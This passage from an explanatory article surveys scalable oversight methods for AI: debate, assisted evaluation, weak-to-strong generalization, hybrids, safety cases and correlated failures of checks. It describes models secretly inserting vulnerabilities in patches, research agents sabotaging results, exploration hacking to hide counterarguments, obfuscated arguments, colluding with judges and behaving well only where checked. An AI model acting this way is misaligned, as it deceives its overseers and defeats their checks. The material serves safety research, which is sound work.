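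Common usage is less careful about how scalable oversight relates to weak-to-strong generalization. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists both weak-to-strong generalization and debate under scalable oversight, while Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call scalable oversight one approach to weak-to-strong generalization.

The objection is right about the experimental setup. Ordinary training on a weak supervisor's labels changes nothing in the feedback loop, and Burns and colleagues used it as their baseline. But the confidence loss, early stopping and correcting labels with Bayes' rule all change what developers do, and these techniques make up the fifth family.

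People disagree in a similar way about what "recursive oversight" covers. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, asked whether the term also includes schemes that get help from AI systems as strong as the one under oversight, such as debate. The definition proposed in reply, building stronger oversight from weaker oversight, would include amplification and recursive reward modelling but not debate. Excluding debate from the term does not imply that it couldn't work for much stronger systems.

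Under that definition, a single debate isn't recursive, because its judge is no stronger afterwards. A series of debates can be recursive if each generation of models judges the next, and Engels and colleagues include this case in their calculations. Recursion therefore describes how developers use a method over time and can't distinguish the families.

### A method that fits none of the families

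*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* presents a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight, which chooses an AI agent's actions after training. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. One of them is a cautious baseline that the designers assume to be safe, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers also score every action. An action's penalty, Δ, is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline, in either direction. The program picks the action with the highest value of

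U − λΔ,

where a larger λ means more caution. If the agent scores an action 0.9 and the baseline 0.3, and the action's penalty is 1.2, the program chooses the action only while λ is below 0.5.

After each action, the program gets feedback on whether the action caused harm and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 after harm and 0 otherwise, α is the harm rate that the designers accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to offset one harmful one. Overman and Bayati, who developed the method, prove that the long-run harm rate won't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

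One test used 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with a 50% chance of receiving a secret instruction to insert a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, seeing only four random files from the project. With a target of 5%, the program chose a patch with a vulnerability for 5.0% of the issues and solved 14.3% of them. Those rates were 55.0% and 29.0% when always choosing the most thorough patch, and 0% and 12.0% when always choosing the least thorough.

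The overseers seem to have contributed little to this result. A program that ignored them and picked the most thorough patch for one in 11 issues, chosen at random, would also have let through vulnerabilities 5% of the time. It would have solved about 13.5% of the issues, which differs from the actual result by about two issues out of 300. The limit on harm came mainly from feedback after each choice on whether the patch contained a vulnerability.

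The method changes the rule for acting on several imperfect judgements. The five families instead change the question, add an opponent, help an evaluator decide, restrict the form of the answer or train a model, so they don't cover everything that researchers call scalable oversight. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is also outside them, because it is about when a person should oversee an agent rather than how. AI control, the search for safeguards that hold even if a deployed system is trying to subvert them, is outside them too. Developers could also improve the judge without changing the rest of the loop, by training the human overseers better or giving them better software without AI.

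The five families cover the main ways to use AI systems or training to get a sound verdict on work that the overseer can't judge unaided. Calibrated Collective Oversight depends on such verdicts, because somebody has to report the harm after each action. It tolerates random errors in these reports, but not a type of harm that nobody notices. If half of all harmful actions go unreported, the recorded rate of harm can be 5% while the true rate is 10%. Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls only a long-run average.

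## Which families can be combined

Calibrated Collective Oversight pools the scores of several overseers. Developers can also combine whole methods in three ways. They can use them in series, with one method producing the labels that another learns from. They can divide the labour, so that each method covers tasks that the other can't. They can also cross-check by using two methods to judge the same work, since one may expose the other's mistakes.

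Using two methods in series adds little if the second would have corrected the same errors on its own. Dividing tasks between methods works only if developers know which tasks each can handle, and using one method to check another helps little if both miss the same faults.

### Two proposals from December 2023

Soon after OpenAI published its work on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, Jan Leike, who took part in the research, listed eight hybrids in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Five of them apply the two approaches in series. In one, people judge a set of debates, a strong model learns from their verdicts with the best weak-to-strong technique available, and that model then judges new debates. In another, developers split a task as far as they can, and a reward model trained on human preferences supervises the smallest parts.

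In one hybrid, developers use scalable oversight wherever people can supervise with AI help. They rely on generalization where evaluating work is no easier than producing it, where labels are very scarce, or where the model will face situations unlike those in training.

The other two are cross-checks. Developers could train a model with scalable oversight, then score it with a reward model trained on human labels with a weak-to-strong technique. Or they could train the model with such a reward model, then see whether people with an AI assistant find problems in its behaviour. If the two methods disagree, something is wrong, but developers can't tell from the disagreement alone which method is at fault. A check kept out of training is also harder to exploit, because the model was never rewarded for passing it. But in the second check, Leike would use the trained model itself as the assistant,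 and it would probably overlook its own mistakes.

Leike also guessed how far a combination might reach. His target, which he calls a rough educated guess, was a model with up to 10,000 times the effective training computation of a human-level one. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10 and the ease of evaluation another 10 to 100, leaving a factor of 10 to 100 for other methods. Multiplying these factors assumes that each method handles cases the others can't.

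### One hybrid, step by step

Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), argue that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction. One of their hybrids joins assisted evaluation to generalization:

1. A language model writes two answers to a question.
2. A human rater asks the model to criticise both answers.
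3. The rater picks the better answer and records how confident they are.
4. Developers train a reward model on the comparisons where the rater was confident. Alternatively, they use all the comparisons and add a loss term that rewards confident predictions.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. They are confident in 600 of their judgments, of which 95% are correct, and unsure of the other 400, of which 60% are correct. The full set of labels is 81% accurate. Keeping only the confident ones removes 160 of the 190 wrong labels and raises accuracy to 95%. It also removes 240 correct labels, probably nearly all from hard cases, so the reward model has to generalize from easy comparisons to hard ones.

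The 30 remaining wrong labels could be the most harmful if the same kind of misleading critique caused most of them. Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in a model's wrong answers after researching them, so raters' confidence may be a poor way to filter out wrong labels when the model being evaluated provides the help.

A later method, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), moves the selection from the rater to the student. A classifier estimates which questions the student, a strong model, can already answer. The student trains on its own labels for those questions and on corrected weak labels for the rest. This keeps a mistaken supervisor from overriding what the student knows, but it also preserves the student's confident mistakes.

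Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe another series that starts with decomposition. A person splits a task and delegates the parts to copies of a weak model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the whole team. Developers add random errors to the labels, hoping the stronger model will learn the task instead of simulating the team, but this noise can't remove the team's systematic mistakes.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also suggest training a model in one subject and relying on it in another. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI safety research, but people are better at evaluating it. Developers could train a model on cryptography with reliable labels and rely on it to apply the same standards to safety research. They think this is likely to be easier than generalizing from easy problems to hard ones, although it would probably be harder for a subject as distant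 as population ethics. A deceptive model could probably tell the two subjects apart and behave well only in cryptography.

### What happened when researchers tried it

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of a series, using small models. A weak supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters labelled answers to science questions from the SciQ dataset. A model with 7 billion parameters supplied background knowledge for each question, and a second copy of the larger model then trained on the labels.

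The background knowledge raised the accuracy of the supervisor's labels from 67.6% to 74.9%, but the student's accuracy rose only from 82.6% to 84.8%, probably because the student was already correcting many of the same errors. If this is typical, Leike's factors overlap and their product overstates what a combination can do. Combining the labels from 11 runs raised their accuracy to 76.8% and the student's to 85.1%. *EnsemW2S* (2025) also combines several weak supervisors, but merges their predictions one token at a time.

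Debate made the labels worse. The supervisor's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.2% after one round and was still only 66.7% after three. The supervisor rejected the claim that organic chemistry is the study of hydrogen when asked directly, but accepted it after reading arguments on both sides. Sang and colleagues suspect that the arguments were too long for such a small model, or that debate doesn't suit questions with objective answers.

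*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reported better results on the same dataset, so the small model is the more likely cause. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers over three turns. Smaller Qwen-7B models read each question and its debate, and learned to judge the answers by training on correct labels. The researchers trained four of these judges on separately sampled debates and averaged their predictions on new questions. Qwen-14B then trained on the averaged labels. The table compares this with a student trained on labels from a single judge that saw no debates. PGR is the performance gap recovered.

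| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Student without debate | Student with debate | Ceiling | PGR without and with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44, 0.76 |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51, 0.69 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30, 0.57 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35, 0.70 |

The gains in PGR look large because the supervisor and the ceiling differed in accuracy by at most 3.9 points. Debate raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. On AnthropicHH, a dataset of human preferences, even the ceiling accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a PGR of 0.70 means very little there.

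Some of the improvement also came from using four judges instead of one. Lang and colleagues found that four judges who read different debates did better than four who read the same debate. The arguments also mattered. When the researchers replaced debate with one-sided consultancy or a simple form of market making, PGR was between 0.25 and 0.47, about the same as with no arguments.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* uses critiques in a series without asking the weak model for a verdict. In each round of training:

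1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. A weaker model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises its answer in light of the critique.
4. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. The strong model, without seeing the critique, trains to predict the words of its original answer as it would if it had seen the critique.

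The last step is called critique distillation because the model learns to work as if a critic had already advised it. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

The method needs an answer key for its filter, which limits what it shows about work nobody can judge. The gains may also come less from the critiques than from the chance to revise. In a test without training, the strong model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 77.8% of the IFEval problems. Revising after critiques raised this to 90.8%, and it still reached 88.0% when the critiques were deliberately chosen because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. But on difficult science questions, such bad critiques removed the whole benefit.

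Radhakrishnan and colleagues recommend testing hybrids both with cooperative models and with copies that a red team has prepared to undermine the method. These three studies used no red team, so they provide little evidence about a model that deliberately gives bad background knowledge or pretends not to understand a critique.

### A safety case in which every part is necessary

Adding a method can improve a system that already works, but some combinations work only when every part is in place. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one such combination. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12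 hours at a time and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre.

The argument rests on four claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being honest in nearly all cases, the agent stays honest during deployment because debate training continues, and the few errors that remain can't add up to unacceptable harm in this setting.

Debate provides the reward, but the agent might avoid learning from it through exploration hacking, in which a model never tries certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, two debaters might both avoid a strong counterargument to hide it from people. Training would appear to have finished, even though honest play would have earned a higher reward. The safety case therefore needs exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters haven't left high-reward strategies untried.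 Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't avoiding better strategies. They say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees.

Thorough exploration helps only if the reward favours honesty, which it doesn't if obfuscated arguments can win. Buhl and colleagues define the right outcome as the verdict of an imagined process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated person judge every path. A real debate should reach the same verdict with far less work. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that the full process would find but the debaters wouldn't. The researchers rely on prover-estimator debate to stop such arguments from winning, but that protocol lacks cross-examination, so a debater could still use a word in different senses in different subclaims. The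 researchers hope a future protocol will combine the two protections.

Even the full process gives wrong answers if the human judgements in it are wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues, however, constructed problems where a few wrong verdicts cause many errors in learning. Those are worst cases, but a debater who looks for a judge's weak points can make bad cases common. The model that simulates human judges could also misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

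The whole argument fails if any part fails, so it is weaker than any single part. If debate, the exploration guarantees, the answer to obfuscated arguments and the human input each had an independent 90% chance of holding up, the chance of all four holding up would be about 66%. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. They suggest adding evidence that doesn't depend on debate, such as tests of the agent's behaviour or internal workings.

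### When two checks miss the same faults

As an extra precaution in the safety case, developers hold several debates about the agent's final paper and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If 10% of faulty papers pass one debate, only 1% would pass two, provided the debates' mistakes are unrelated. But the mistakes are likely to be related if both debates use the same models and the same judge.

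In general, if two checks each miss a share p of faults and their misses have correlation φ, the share that both miss is

p² + φp(1 − p).

The table sets p to 10%. The correlation of 0.41 is what Shi and colleagues found between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 is what they found between the errors of two models. The last column shows how poor a second check with uncorrelated errors could be and still do equally well.

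| Correlation of misses | Faults that both checks miss | Miss rate of an equally good unrelated check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.41 | 4.7% | 47% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

A developer who already has one model checking the work would therefore gain more from an unrelated method that misses half of faults than from a second model that misses a tenth. The exact figures are uncertain because Shi and colleagues measured judges with an error rate of about one third, and the correlation between models' mistakes may differ when mistakes are rarer.

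The correlation can also rise when one judge reads the other's arguments. In three pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge's recall, meaning the share of relevant cases it identified, was between 0.78 and 0.90 when the critic was right and between 0.47 and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Part of this difference may arise because questions that mislead the critic are also harder for the judge. Still, a critic and a judge that reads its arguments shouldn't count as two separate checks.

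Leike hopes that many different checks will make lying too difficult. These checks test whether a model's answers agree with its answers to separate parts of the question, its own critiques, its answers to rephrased versions of the question, and what researchers find inside the network. A model that passes every check is either truthful or lying extremely consistently, and with enough checks, lying would require more skill than the model has. This is a good argument about deliberate lies, but it doesn't cover sincere mistakes, because a model that has learned a retracted study's conclusion as fact will repeat it consistently without any effort.

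### Which techniques fail under the same conditions

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined shared failure more broadly in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They begin with an example in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They then examine which of seven techniques fail under each of seven conditions.

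RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share almost all their failure conditions, because each adjusts a pretrained model using judgements of its work. All three can fail if evaluating work is no easier than producing it, if the model only pretends to share its developers' goals, or if the model generalizes badly from its safety training. As AI ability rises, RLHF fails once people can't judge the work, while the other two are at risk if ability jumps suddenly between one generation of models and the next.

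By the same analysis, debate and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven conditions, including collusion between AI systems. Debate's main advantage is with a model that only pretends to be aligned, which Dung and Mai think an honest opponent can expose. That seems too optimistic, since Buhl and colleagues require exploration guarantees and continued training for this case.

Iterated amplification does much better in Dung and Mai's table, where its only problems are high cost and bad generalization, though they add in the text that deception and collusion could affect it too. They also assume that amplification teaches a model its skills without pretraining. OpenAI's book-summarising system started from GPT-3, so decomposition as researchers have practised it doesn't have the advantage of avoiding pretraining.

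Dung and Mai find debate most promising when paired with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity along directions associated with concepts such as honesty. The two methods share only one failure condition, bad generalization from safety training. Representation engineering lies outside the five families, and Dung and Mai don't know whether it is compatible with debate. They call their analysis exploratory because it lists failure conditions without estimating how likely each one is and doesn't include formal proofs.

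### The ten pairs

Formal proofs are the most natural family to combine with the others, because there is no reason to expect a proof checker to make the same mistakes as a language model. They cover only part of most work, so other methods can check the rest. In the report of 1,024 claims, Lean could check the 1,000 that can take a formal proof, and a debate or a critic could help with the other 24. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies a similar idea to advice from a single AI. The AI may argue however it likes, but the user accepts a claim only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of approving a false one.

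Exact checks can also supplement judgements of individual steps. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with rewards for the reasoning process and shifts the balance between them during training. The paper suggests that this can guide a model even where labels are missing, but warns that automatic rewards may increase reward hacking if they are not carefully monitored.

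Researchers have paid more attention to combining debate or critiques with generalization. These combinations are easy to test with existing models, but both methods depend on what the same strong model has learned and how much of it its outputs reveal.

| Pair | How they complement each other | What both assume | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition and debate | Debate follows one path, so the judge needn't see every part | The question splits into parts that people can judge | Small trials with people, such as Ought's on film reviews |
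| Decomposition and assisted evaluation | Assistants take over the parts they are confident about | The fault is visible in one of the parts | Shi and colleagues' subtasks, which hurt accuracy where the model was wrong |
| Decomposition and checkable answers | Step judgements catch lucky answers, and exact checks catch wrong results | Correct parts add up to good work | Mixed rewards in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* |
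| Decomposition and generalization | People label the small parts, and a model extends their judgement | What people can judge resembles what they can't | Distillation in iterated amplification, on simple algorithms |
| Debate and assisted evaluation | An opponent exposes answers that exploit an AI evaluator | The evaluator checks what others point out | Kenton and colleagues, where a critic reduced reward hacking |
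| Debate and checkable answers | Exact tools settle some disputes, and debate covers the rest | Good answers have reasons that someone can write down | Little direct evidence |
| Debate and generalization | Debate improves the labels, and the student corrects some remaining errors | The strong model knows the answer | No gain for Sang and colleagues, small gains for Lang and colleagues |
| Assisted evaluation and checkable answers | A critic looks for gaps in the specification, and a program checks the proof | Somebody can tell what the specification should require | A protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* |
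| Assisted evaluation and generalization | Assistance improves the labels, and the student goes beyond them | The strong model's knowledge is sound where the overseer's is not | Gains for Sang and colleagues and in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* |
| Checkable answers and generalization | Exact checks supply trusted labels for training | Checkable problems resemble the others in the ways that matter | Proposed by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, with little direct evidence |
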